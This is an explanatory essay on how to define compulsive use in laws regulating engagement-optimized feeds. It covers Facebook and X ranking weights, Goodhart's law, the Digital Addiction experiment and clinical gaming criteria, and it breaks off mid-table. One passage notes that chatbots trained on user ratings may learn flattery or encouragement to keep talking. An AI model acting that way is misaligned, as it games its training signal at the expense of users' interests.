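# Defining compulsive use precisely enough to regulate the AI systems that optimize for engagement

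## What an engagement-optimizing system pursues, and where a rule can intervene

Companies tune social media feeds and some chatbots to raise measures of *engagement*, which is anything users do that a service can log, such as minutes watched, clicks, replies and return visits. Some of this use is *compulsive*, which here means that a person has trouble controlling it and continues despite harm, whether or not a doctor would call it a disorder. Several US states have passed laws on "addictive feeds", EU regulators write of "addictive design", and China restricts minors' use. In 2026, claims that such products had injured young users went to trial in the United States.

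All of these efforts depend on defining which use, or which way of producing use, is harmful. A rule cannot simply forbid engagement, because people also return to services that serve them well. The definition is hard to write without knowing what the software computes.

### How a feed ranks items

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains why companies build it around engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who return, but the software can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement data, because the platform records whether the person liked, answered or scrolled past each post. Engagement is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that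 stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a plainer commercial reason, which is that session length, engagement and return visits represent the attention that companies sell to advertisers.

The software first gathers candidate items. For each one, a machine learning model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and sorts the items by the sum:

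score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, P₁ is the predicted probability that u takes action 1 (such as a like) on seeing i, and w₁ is the weight on that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, while people at the company set the weights.

X, formerly Twitter, describes its feed in these terms, and the formula that the *New York Times* reported for TikTok in 2021 has the same form. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reproduces a simplified version that adds four products, one each for a like, a comment, playing the video at all, and playing time. The *Times* did not define the symbols, but the playing-time term apparently uses an estimated duration where the others use a probability, so the formula can count time directly.

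Facebook's 2018 weights show how much a feed's ranking depends on the numbers people choose. That year the company rebuilt its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal company documents to describe the point system, which gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, also based on leaked documents, puts text comments at 15 to 30 points in January 2018.

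Suppose the feed has two candidate posts for one user, a cousin's holiday photographs and a quarrel about a local road scheme. The probabilities below are invented, and the example omits the multipliers Facebook applied for friends, group members and strangers.

| Post | Like (weight 1) | Reaction (weight 5) | Comment | Score if a comment weighs 30 | Score if a comment weighs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
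| Holiday photographs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.20 | 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.15 = 1.05 |
| Road quarrel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 + 0.25 + 1.20 = 1.55 | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.95 |

Lowering the comment weight from 30 points to 15 moves the photographs above the quarrel, and the order flips at about 18.3. Someone has edited only that number, while the user, the posts and the predictive model have stayed the same.

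Such weights are easy to misread because they multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. On 13 August 2026 X published the weights its code was then using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. People wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a huge weight to matter. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.012.

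Viewing time can add a lot to a post's score despite its small weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the same code, reports that X gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. By raw arithmetic, a predicted 60 seconds adds 0.24, nearly ten times what the 5% chance of a like adds, though any rescaling inside the model would change the real contributions. Viewing time is probably the most relevant term for compulsive use, and a table of weights alone would make it look negligible.

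The system does more than compute the sum. X's software also multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, ranks repeated posts by the same author lower, and reshuffles the top of the list for variety. Narayanan acknowledges in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the engagement calculation may be a small fraction of a platform's code, but it is still the core of the logic.

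### Three meanings of "target"

An *optimization target*, or objective, is the quantity that a company builds or trains a system to increase. People use the term for three different things, and a legal definition has to pick one. The Facebook case is unusually well documented, so it can illustrate all three.

The *stated target* is what the company announces. In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the ranking would now favour posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. According to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz read, the company also had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people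 might eventually stop using the service.

The *training signal* consists of the logged actions from which the model learns and the weights that combine its predictions. Nothing in the 2018 point system measured well-being. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, to set the points Facebook analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, then estimated how many additional original posts people would write in response. The weight on a comment thus reflected, at least in part, how well comments keep people posting. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that reaction emojis got five points because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would suggest, although an angry face counted as much as a heart.

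The *learned behaviour* is what the trained system does once it is running. Nobody at Facebook instructed the software to favour divisive topics, yet a 2019 report summarized by Nieman Lab found that the change had pushed up articles on subjects such as abortion, religion and guns. Publishers and political parties adapted too, according to documents that Hagey and Horwitz read. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". Two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the algorithm. Narayanan would call this an emergent effect, because the ranking and people's responses to it produced it together, which makes it hard to separate what the system does from what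 its users do.

Peretti had reasons to complain, since his business depended on Facebook traffic, and a Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The case is still strong evidence that a stated target, a training signal and a learned behaviour can differ. But it is no evidence that the 2018 weights made anyone's use compulsive, because the documents are about anger and misinformation, and time spent on the platform fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had said it would.

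Good intentions would not close the gap either. Platforms infer what people want from what they do, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this inference can fail even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness.

The same applies to a chatbot when its developer trains it on user approval, using ratings of its answers instead of likes and replies as the training signal. The stated target is usually helpfulness, but the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, which may include flattery or encouragement to keep talking.

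### Four things a rule can name

A drafter can restrict such a system by naming a purpose, a design feature, an effect on users, or an amount of use. The sentences in this table are invented. In the third, *functional impairment* means significant damage to a person's work, study, relationships, health or daily life.

| What the sentence names | Example of legal text | Evidence that would settle a case |
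|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "No provider shall design a recommender system for the purpose of causing compulsive use." | What people at the company intended |
| Design feature | "No provider shall show a minor a feed that loads further items without a request from the user." | The product itself |
| Effect | "No provider shall operate a feed that causes functional impairment in a substantial number of its users." | Users' lives, and what caused the damage |
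| Amount of use | "A provider shall close a minor's feed after 60 minutes of use in one day." | The usage log |

The scope of the purpose sentence depends on how a court reads "purpose". Facebook's announced aim in 2018 was well-being, and its unannounced aim was to stop a decline in comments and posting. Neither is an aim to cause compulsive use. The sentence would cover such a company only if a court treated seeking more engagement as equivalent to seeking compulsive use, and it would then cover nearly every feed on the market.

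A rule on design features can also apply inside the ranking formula, where it can restrict the data behind the predictions, the actions that count, or the weights. California's SB 976 restricts the data. EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), filed in defence of the law, describes the law's addictive-feeds provision as a limit on the categories of personal data that companies can use to build feeds for minors. Weights would be a worse choice because they change so quickly that a statute fixing them would be out of date before it took effect. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each code release with the help of an AI model, traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months.

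The other two sentences regulate what the formula produces without regulating the formula itself. Engineers can choose how to comply, but the company must either predict harm to its users or interrupt people whose use does them no harm.

### Precise rules and open standards

Once lawmakers choose what a law should name, they must still decide how exactly to name it. Lawyers distinguish a *rule* in the narrow sense, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, from a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. The best-known economic analysis of the distinction is *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard. Kaplow defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency works out much of what a standard requires afterwards, case by case.

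A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to study the problem and fix the number in advance. Standards are more expensive to follow and enforce, since everyone they govern must guess, or pay a lawyer to guess, what a court will later decide, and each court must then decide. Kaplow therefore argues that rules make more sense for conduct that occurs often and in similar forms, because the cost of one study is spread over many cases, while standards suit conduct that is rare or highly varied. Kaplow also warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, because a rule can be as complicated as its drafters like.

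Companies constantly change how their feeds rank content. This favours a rule over a standard, because a standard would raise a legal question about every change. But the changes also make a rule go out of date.

Any of the four things can be written as a standard or as a rule. For an amount of use, "excessive use" is a standard and "60 minutes" is a rule. The effect sentence in the table is a standard because it says "substantial number" and because impairment comes in degrees. A drafter could turn it into a rule by requiring that, in a yearly survey, no more than 2% of a service's users under 18 reach a fixed *cutoff* on a named questionnaire. The cutoff is the score at which a person counts as a case. Psychiatrists would need to judge whether any questionnaire is suitable for this.

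A number in a law is also subject to *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it as a target, because people start to work on the measure rather than the thing it stands for. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Creators responded with misleading and sexualized thumbnails, clicks stopped being a good sign of interest, and YouTube switched to expected watch time. Facebook came to protect the points themselves. When staff proposed in 2020 to remove a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," Lars Backstrom, a Facebook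 vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz.

X now seems to be dealing with the same problem. Its code contains labels for posts that push people to reply, and X says a post with such a label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the penalty is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

In all of these cases the company set the target, but a statute that fixes a measure also sets one. The regulated company then has a reason to improve its score on that measure by whatever route is cheapest.

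### Three tests for a definition

If companies cannot tell in advance whether they comply with a rule, careful ones will drop harmless features and bold ones will risk litigation. In the United States, the rule could also be challenged as unconstitutionally *vague*, meaning too unclear for people to know what it forbids.

X is close to the best case for an outsider trying to check a recommender, since Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) calls it the only major social network to publish elements of its system. But researchers told Engadget that the code X released in January 2026 was of little use for understanding how the feed works, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the training data and the final model were missing. The August release went much further by including the working weights and the training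 code. However, it supplies synthetic data for experiments, so an outsider still cannot see what the model predicts for a real fifteen-year-old. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan's commentary on an earlier release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also warns that people can use published weights to game the ranking.

The definition should cover people whose use is compulsive and damaging, exclude those who use a service heavily and are glad of it, and continue to do both after companies have adjusted to it.

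The 60-minute sentence gives clear advance notice and is easy to check, because compliance depends only on logged time. But it tracks harm poorly, because a teenager who spends two hours a day talking to friends who live far away is over the limit, while one who loses sleep over 50 minutes of use at three in the morning is under it. The functional-impairment sentence names the harm directly, but an engineer about to launch a ranking change cannot know whether the change will break that law.

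## Separating compulsive use from use that people want

Logged time cannot separate welcome use from harmful use, so a drafter needs another criterion. One candidate from economics is to count use as harmful if the person would turn it down on reflection, for instance when planning the evening beforehand. That judgment is the person's *considered preference*. Recommender systems usually rely instead on *revealed preference*, the assumption that people want whatever they choose.

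### Two processes in one user

A party host sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues use this example to introduce a model in which two processes share control of a user's behavior. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is deliberate. It decides whether to open the app and, when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1, whether to leave.

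The model has four parameters:

- p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants to continue.
- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

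A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them leaves the user better off by v̄ − W. After system 2 has had enough, the session runs on for as long as system 1 keeps responding, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

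expected value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, system 2 foresees this and stays away, and both quantities fall to zero. The table uses invented values of 1 for W and 1.5 for v̄.

| Content on offer | p | q | Session length (items) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
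| At the limit | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |

Two of the rows have sessions of 13 items, but the user values one at 2 and the other at 6.5. A company that logs only session length cannot tell them apart. If it can change only p, and it keeps every change that lengthens sessions, it will move towards the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The user quits slightly beyond that point, which would explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

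Tempting items may also be more valuable, so moreishness is not always bad. If v̄ rises by 0.4 times p, for example, the user's valuation climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then declines. A ban on anything that appeals to impulse would therefore remove some things users are glad to have.

The model leaves out people who keep returning to a service despite harm, which matters for regulation because compulsive use includes them. In the model, a user's deliberate process predicts correctly and can always stay away, so nobody who keeps returning is worse off on average than they would be without the service. Representing people who return despite harm would require either habits that strengthen with use or users who misjudge their future behaviour, and the model includes neither.

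### A different objective for the recommender

If session length is the wrong quantity to maximize, an engineer needs another. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two scores for each user: *enrichment*, the value the user gets from it, and *temptation*, its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score, which is

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

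where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight this user gives to enrichment when choosing. An ordinary recommender offers whatever the user is most likely to pick. Anwar and colleagues instead maximize the enrichment of what the person ends up doing, and they count activities off the platform.

The next table adapts their examples, with invented scores and λ at 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
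|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Lecture | 6 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 8 | 6 |

If a student would otherwise be revising, the best recommendation is the lecture, because the student will decline it and go back to revising, which has an enrichment of 8. The cat video would hold the student's attention and yield 2. If the student would otherwise be gambling, they will decline the lecture and gamble, so the best recommendation is the science show, which is tempting enough for them to choose over gambling and yields 5. But a student with an exam would also choose the show over revising, and would lose 3 points of enrichment. Whether a recommendation harms someone therefore depends on what they would otherwise be doing, which neither a platform nor a regulator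 normally knows.

Anwar and colleagues estimate both scores from the choices people made and the ratings they gave afterwards. This works only if every user's ratings reflect enrichment more than their choices do. The platform must also detect when someone leaves for something else and know how enriching those other activities are on average, perhaps from short surveys. The attractiveness of the alternatives must follow a known statistical distribution.

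The method beat recommenders based on clicks or ratings, both in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and with real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. MovieLens does not record which films people were shown but did not choose, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation did not influence the ratings. These tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they do not establish whether the assumptions hold for real users. Anwar and colleagues also say the model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people pick an item, better than X or Instagram, where people consume almost everything the feed shows them.

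### The Digital Addiction experiment

In *Digital Addiction* (2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much of people's actual use is unwanted. They define addiction as the combination of habit formation, meaning that use today raises demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. These self-control problems resemble the impaired control that clinicians look for in addictive disorders, but the economic definition does not also require that the use cause harm.

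The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, and the final sample was 1,933 Android users. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded them spending an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The "social media" in the study's headline figure therefore includes 44 minutes a day of web browsing.

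Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a later three-week period. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less than people without the offer. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of habit.

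Separately, a randomly chosen 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. They received no payment for setting limits, but about 89% set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

The estimate of 31% comes from combining the two results:

1. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so they treat the whole reduction as use that people would not have chosen in advance.
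2. Without those minutes, habits would weaken and use would fall further. The rate at which the effect of the payments faded implies that each extra minute of daily use, if it lasts, creates demand for about 0.49 of a minute more.
3. The long-run effect is therefore 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

So the experiment measured about half of the 31% directly, and the rest comes from the model of habit. The modelled half is less secure, because the model predicts that the effect of the limits would grow over the 12 weeks as habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people's motivation may have faded.

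Other assumptions could make the figure too low or too high. If the limits removed only part of the problem, the true share is higher. Most of the paper's alternative calculations also give a higher share, as does reweighting the sample to resemble the US population. But the surveys guided people through setting limits at the level they had called ideal, which may have produced some of the reduction. The model also assumes that demand is linear and that one person's use does not affect another's.

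Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimated the average cost of this overuse at only $4.62 per person over three weeks. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly, though a few weeks may be too short to detect such changes. Still, exceeding one's own plan seems to be very common and, for most people, much less serious than functional impairment.

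### The case for trusting choices

Some economists would deny that people can overuse something they choose to use. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described consumers who know that using something today will make them want more of it later, and who take this into account. On this view, a person who forms a habit has judged it worth having, so heavy use is evidence of value. The habit can even resemble an investment, as when someone builds up a circle of online friends. A regulator could still act against deception or harm to others, but not to protect users from their own decisions.

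Allcott and colleagues announced the payments three weeks in advance, which let them test the theory's prediction that rational addicts would start cutting down at once to enter the paid period with a weaker habit. The model predicts an early reduction of about 16 minutes a day if people are fully forward-looking. The actual reduction in the second half of the waiting period was about 2 minutes a day, or 12% of the prediction. Over all three weeks it was 5 minutes, but most of that came right after the announcement, when the theory predicts the smallest reduction. Yet participants forecast quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, so they understood their habits but did not act on that knowledge.

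People who pay to restrict themselves are more direct evidence against revealed preference. Someone whose choices always match their wants has no reason to give up money to lose an option. In the experiment, participants with access to the limits were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three more weeks, and 58% would give up at least some money.

The other 42%, however, would give up nothing, and before the study only 5% used any app to limit their phone use. The limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22, mainly because many participants could extend a limit when they reached it and often did. The extensions may have been lapses from what people really wanted, or they may have been better-informed decisions than the limits, which people set without knowing how the day would go. The usage data fit both readings.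 Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate system's preferences are the person's actual ones. A legislature would have to defend that assumption, at least for adults. The payments are good evidence that people's choices do not always reveal what they want, but people can also be wrong when they choose in advance.

### Asking about regret and intention

More recent studies compare use with what people say about it afterwards, or with what they had planned. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did (standardized coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the analysis included both, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18. People also regretted sessions more at night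 and after using a productivity app, when they had presumably put off something that mattered. The sample is small, and participants reported their intentions afterwards, so a session that left them annoyed may have seemed longer than planned. But the result agrees with an older and much larger study of 86,402 app sessions by Lukoff and colleagues, which found that duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt.

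A company's records rarely show what its users intended, but Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, found a case where they might. A US platform sells drama series in one-minute episodes, which viewers unlock with tokens. For the most popular series, which has 80 episodes, the $4.99 pack unlocked about eight episodes at 62 cents each, while the $29.99 pack covered the whole series at 37 cents each. A viewer who intends to watch the whole series should buy the large pack, so someone who repeatedly buys the small pack apparently planned to stop each time. The paper's latest abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), reports that paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended.

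Bao attributes this to temptation lasting longer than a clip. Suppose a viewer loses 1 point of value for every minute of watching but feels a pull worth 3 points a minute for the next two minutes. A one-minute clip seems to offer −1 + 3 = 2 points, so the viewer watches it, then faces the same choice again. A ten-minute video seems to offer −10 + 6 = −4 points, so the viewer stops. Bao now estimates that the pull lasts 11.2 minutes on average, but the 2025 draft of *Just One More Clip* gave 6.6, so the estimate depends heavily on the modelling.

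The 82% also needs careful interpretation, because a viewer who is unsure about a series may sensibly buy small packs at first. Bao calculates how much buyers would have saved at various points in the series by choosing the $9.99 pack instead of a first $4.99 pack. On average, they would have saved money only between episodes 40 and 70. At other points the small pack was cheaper, as one would expect if buyers were being reasonably cautious. Some of the gap is therefore probably not a failure of self-control.

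On reflection, people can also object to what a feed shows them, as well as how long they stay. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to other groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

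One approach is to ask people what they want and build the feed from their answers. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who had described their wishes in an interview approved of 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 50% in a baseline feed. But the interview also led them to rate every feed lower, including the baseline, perhaps because it made them think harder about what they wanted. In *Compass* (2026), people could write down their preferences while scrolling. They felt more in control, but the time they spent watching content they had asked to avoid did not differ significantly from a comparison group's.

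### Considered preference as a legal test

A statute could define use of a service as compulsive if the user would reject it on reflection. This definition fits the intuition that something can be wrong with use even when nobody forces it on the user. It would also exclude the two hours a teenager happily spends on the service with friends who live far away.

The sentence would first need to specify what kind of reflection counts. The interviews show that questioning people can change their answers. The alternative they are offered can also change their answers. Brookings (2026) published an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students who used TikTok and Instagram frequently. The average student would have paid to remove the platforms from the whole campus, and fear of missing out was a key reason students who felt this way kept using them. On reflection, such a student might refuse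 to quit alone but gladly vote to have everyone quit, and those two answers support opposite conclusions about whether the student wants to use the platforms.

Even with the question fixed, the test would cover too many people. Most participants in the Digital Addiction experiment used the apps at least somewhat more than they would have without self-control problems, so the test would treat an extra ten minutes before bed as compulsive. A threshold for excess use would help, because the amount varies widely. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates the excess at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. However, a threshold in minutes still wouldn't measure the damage.

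The test would also miss people who need protection, since they may not recognize the problem or want help with it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a review of 14 studies in which, on average, only 22% of people took up commitment devices that penalize them for breaking their own plans. It also cites research in which the people with the most inconsistent preferences were the least likely to want such a device. Willingness to pay for a restriction is therefore poor evidence about an individual, since a refusal could come from a contented user or from someone in serious trouble. The test is also hard to apply to adolescents, whom many of the laws in question exist to protect. Allcott and colleagues had no participants under 18, and they suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled long-run preferences about social media.

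Compulsive use is even harder to prove for a single person. An average reduction of 22 minutes a day could mean that everyone cut 22 minutes, or that a quarter of people cut 88 and the rest cut nothing. Nobody can observe the same person over the same weeks both with and without limits. The 22% and 13% figures depend on a model that converts the limits people set for themselves into minutes of unwanted use. The earlier working paper estimated 26% instead of 22% from the same experiment. Ahmed and colleagues could predict regret to a useful standard for only 5 of 19 people. In a simulation, the problem disappears because the researchers write the rewards and know the optimal policy. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) defines an addicted agent as one that does not follow that policy.

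Considered preference is easier to use as a test of a product feature than as a test of a person. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time later. A regulator could test this on groups, for example by switching autoplay on for a random half of users and then letting everyone set a limit for the following week. If the half with autoplay chose tighter limits, that would count against the feature, and the regulator would not have to diagnose anyone. Allcott and colleagues say that both policy and litigation need more research of this kind. Such research could support a rule about autoplay, but it could not establish that a particular fifteen-year-old uses a service compulsively. To establish that, someone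 has to examine the fifteen-year-old for signs such as failed attempts to cut down and damage to sleep or schoolwork.

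## Defining compulsive use in the clinic: criteria, questionnaires and cutoffs

A clinician who examines a fifteen-year-old for compulsive use has to decide whether the patient meets the definition. This requires an *operational definition*, a rule for deciding from observations whether a case falls under a concept. Psychiatrists take most of their operational definitions from two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose fifth edition (DSM-5) appeared in 2013 and whose revised text (DSM-5-TR) followed in 2022. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11), which governments adopted in 2019.

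As of June 2026, neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 had a diagnosis for social media use, according to Kuntz (2026) in *Engineered Addiction*. DSM-5 recognizes only one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder (*Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions*, 2025), and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. ICD-11 recognizes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Marc Potenza, an addiction psychiatrist at Yale, told Kuntz that a clinician could potentially use the ICD-11 category "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". That category would provide a code for the patient's file but no agreed list of symptoms.

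Neither manual specifies a number of hours, either. The American Psychiatric Association's *Technology Addictions*, a guide for the public, states that no specific number is problematic. Of two children who play for two or three hours a night, one may have good grades and plenty of friends while the other may be failing at school.

### The gaming criteria

Researchers who study social media usually borrow the criteria for gaming and replace the word "games". The table lists the nine DSM-5 criteria, following Pontes, Schivinski and colleagues (2019), *Laxer Clinical Criteria for Gaming Disorder May Hinder Future Efforts*. It pairs each criterion with the closest ICD-11 requirement and the closest item in the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, the most widely used questionnaire on the subject. The matches are approximate.

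| DSM-5: any five within 12 months | ICD-11: all required | Bergen scale item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preoccupation with games | | Salience |
| 2. Withdrawal symptoms when gaming is taken away | | Withdrawal |
| 3. Tolerance, meaning a need to spend more and more time on games | | Tolerance |
| 4. Unsuccessful attempts to control gaming | Impaired control | Relapse |
| 5. Loss of interest in earlier hobbies | Gaming takes priority over other interests and daily activities | |
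| 6. Continued excessive use despite knowing about the problems it causes | Gaming continues or escalates despite negative consequences | |
| 7. Deceiving family members, therapists or others about the amount of gaming | | |
| 8. Gaming to escape or relieve a negative mood | | Mood modification |
| 9. Jeopardizing or losing a significant relationship, job or opportunity | Significant impairment in an important area of life | Conflict |

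The ICD-11 pattern must normally last at least 12 months, but a clinician can accept a shorter period if the symptoms are severe and the patient meets every other requirement. The impairment requirement has become broader. The version that Pontes and colleagues quoted in 2019 required functional impairment, but the version reproduced in CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, a page in a French medical catalogue, can be met by "marked distress or significant impairment". A statute that simply referred to ICD-11 would therefore also cover people who are distressed but still functioning, so a legislature that wanted to require impairment would have to write that in.

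### What five of nine permits

A patient can meet exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of the DSM-5 criteria. The number of qualifying combinations is therefore

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

which is half of the 512 possible patterns of symptoms. Two patients with five symptoms each have ten between them, drawn from a list of nine, so they must share at least one. They need not share more. Suppose one patient is preoccupied with games, feels withdrawal, needs more and more time, plays to escape low moods, and lies about it. Another has tried and failed to cut down, dropped all other hobbies, carried on despite knowing the damage, lost a job over it, and lies about it. Both have five symptoms, and the lying is all they have in common.

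Unlike the second patient, the first meets none of three criteria that matter for identifying compulsive use: failed attempts at control, continuing despite problems, and losing something important. Seven of the 256 combinations leave out all three, and 93 leave out failed attempts at control.

Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, reply to this objection that most DSM-5 diagnoses allow such variety. They add that a diagnosis requires significant distress or impairment as well as enough symptoms, which would exclude a contented enthusiast with five symptoms. A questionnaire or statute that copies the nine items but omits this requirement loses that safeguard.

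ICD-11 requires every element, so only one combination qualifies. A short list like this can be harder to satisfy than a longer one that requires only some of its items. Pontes and colleagues thought the WHO's approach was laxer because its list is shorter, and worried about overdiagnosis. But *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) reviews later comparisons in which ICD-11 set the higher threshold, mainly because it puts more weight on impairment.

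### From answers to cases

Interviewing thousands of people is expensive, so most studies use questionnaires. The Bergen scale has six items, covering how much social media dominates a person's thoughts (salience), the need for more of it (tolerance), its use to relieve bad feelings (mood modification), failed attempts to cut down (relapse), distress without it (withdrawal), and damage to work or studies (conflict). People answer each item from 1, "very rarely", to 5, "very often", so totals range from 6 to 30.

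Researchers convert the six numbers into a yes or a no in several ways. Some count a total of 24 or more as a yes. Others count symptoms, treating a symptom as present if the answer is at least 3 or, more strictly, at least 4. They then require either all six symptoms (a *monothetic* rule) or more than half of them, so at least four (a *polythetic* rule). The four people in this table are invented, and their answers follow the order of the items above.

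| Answers | Total | Total of 24 or more | All six at 4+ | Four at 4+ | All six at 3+ | Four at 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 14 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 24 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 24 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
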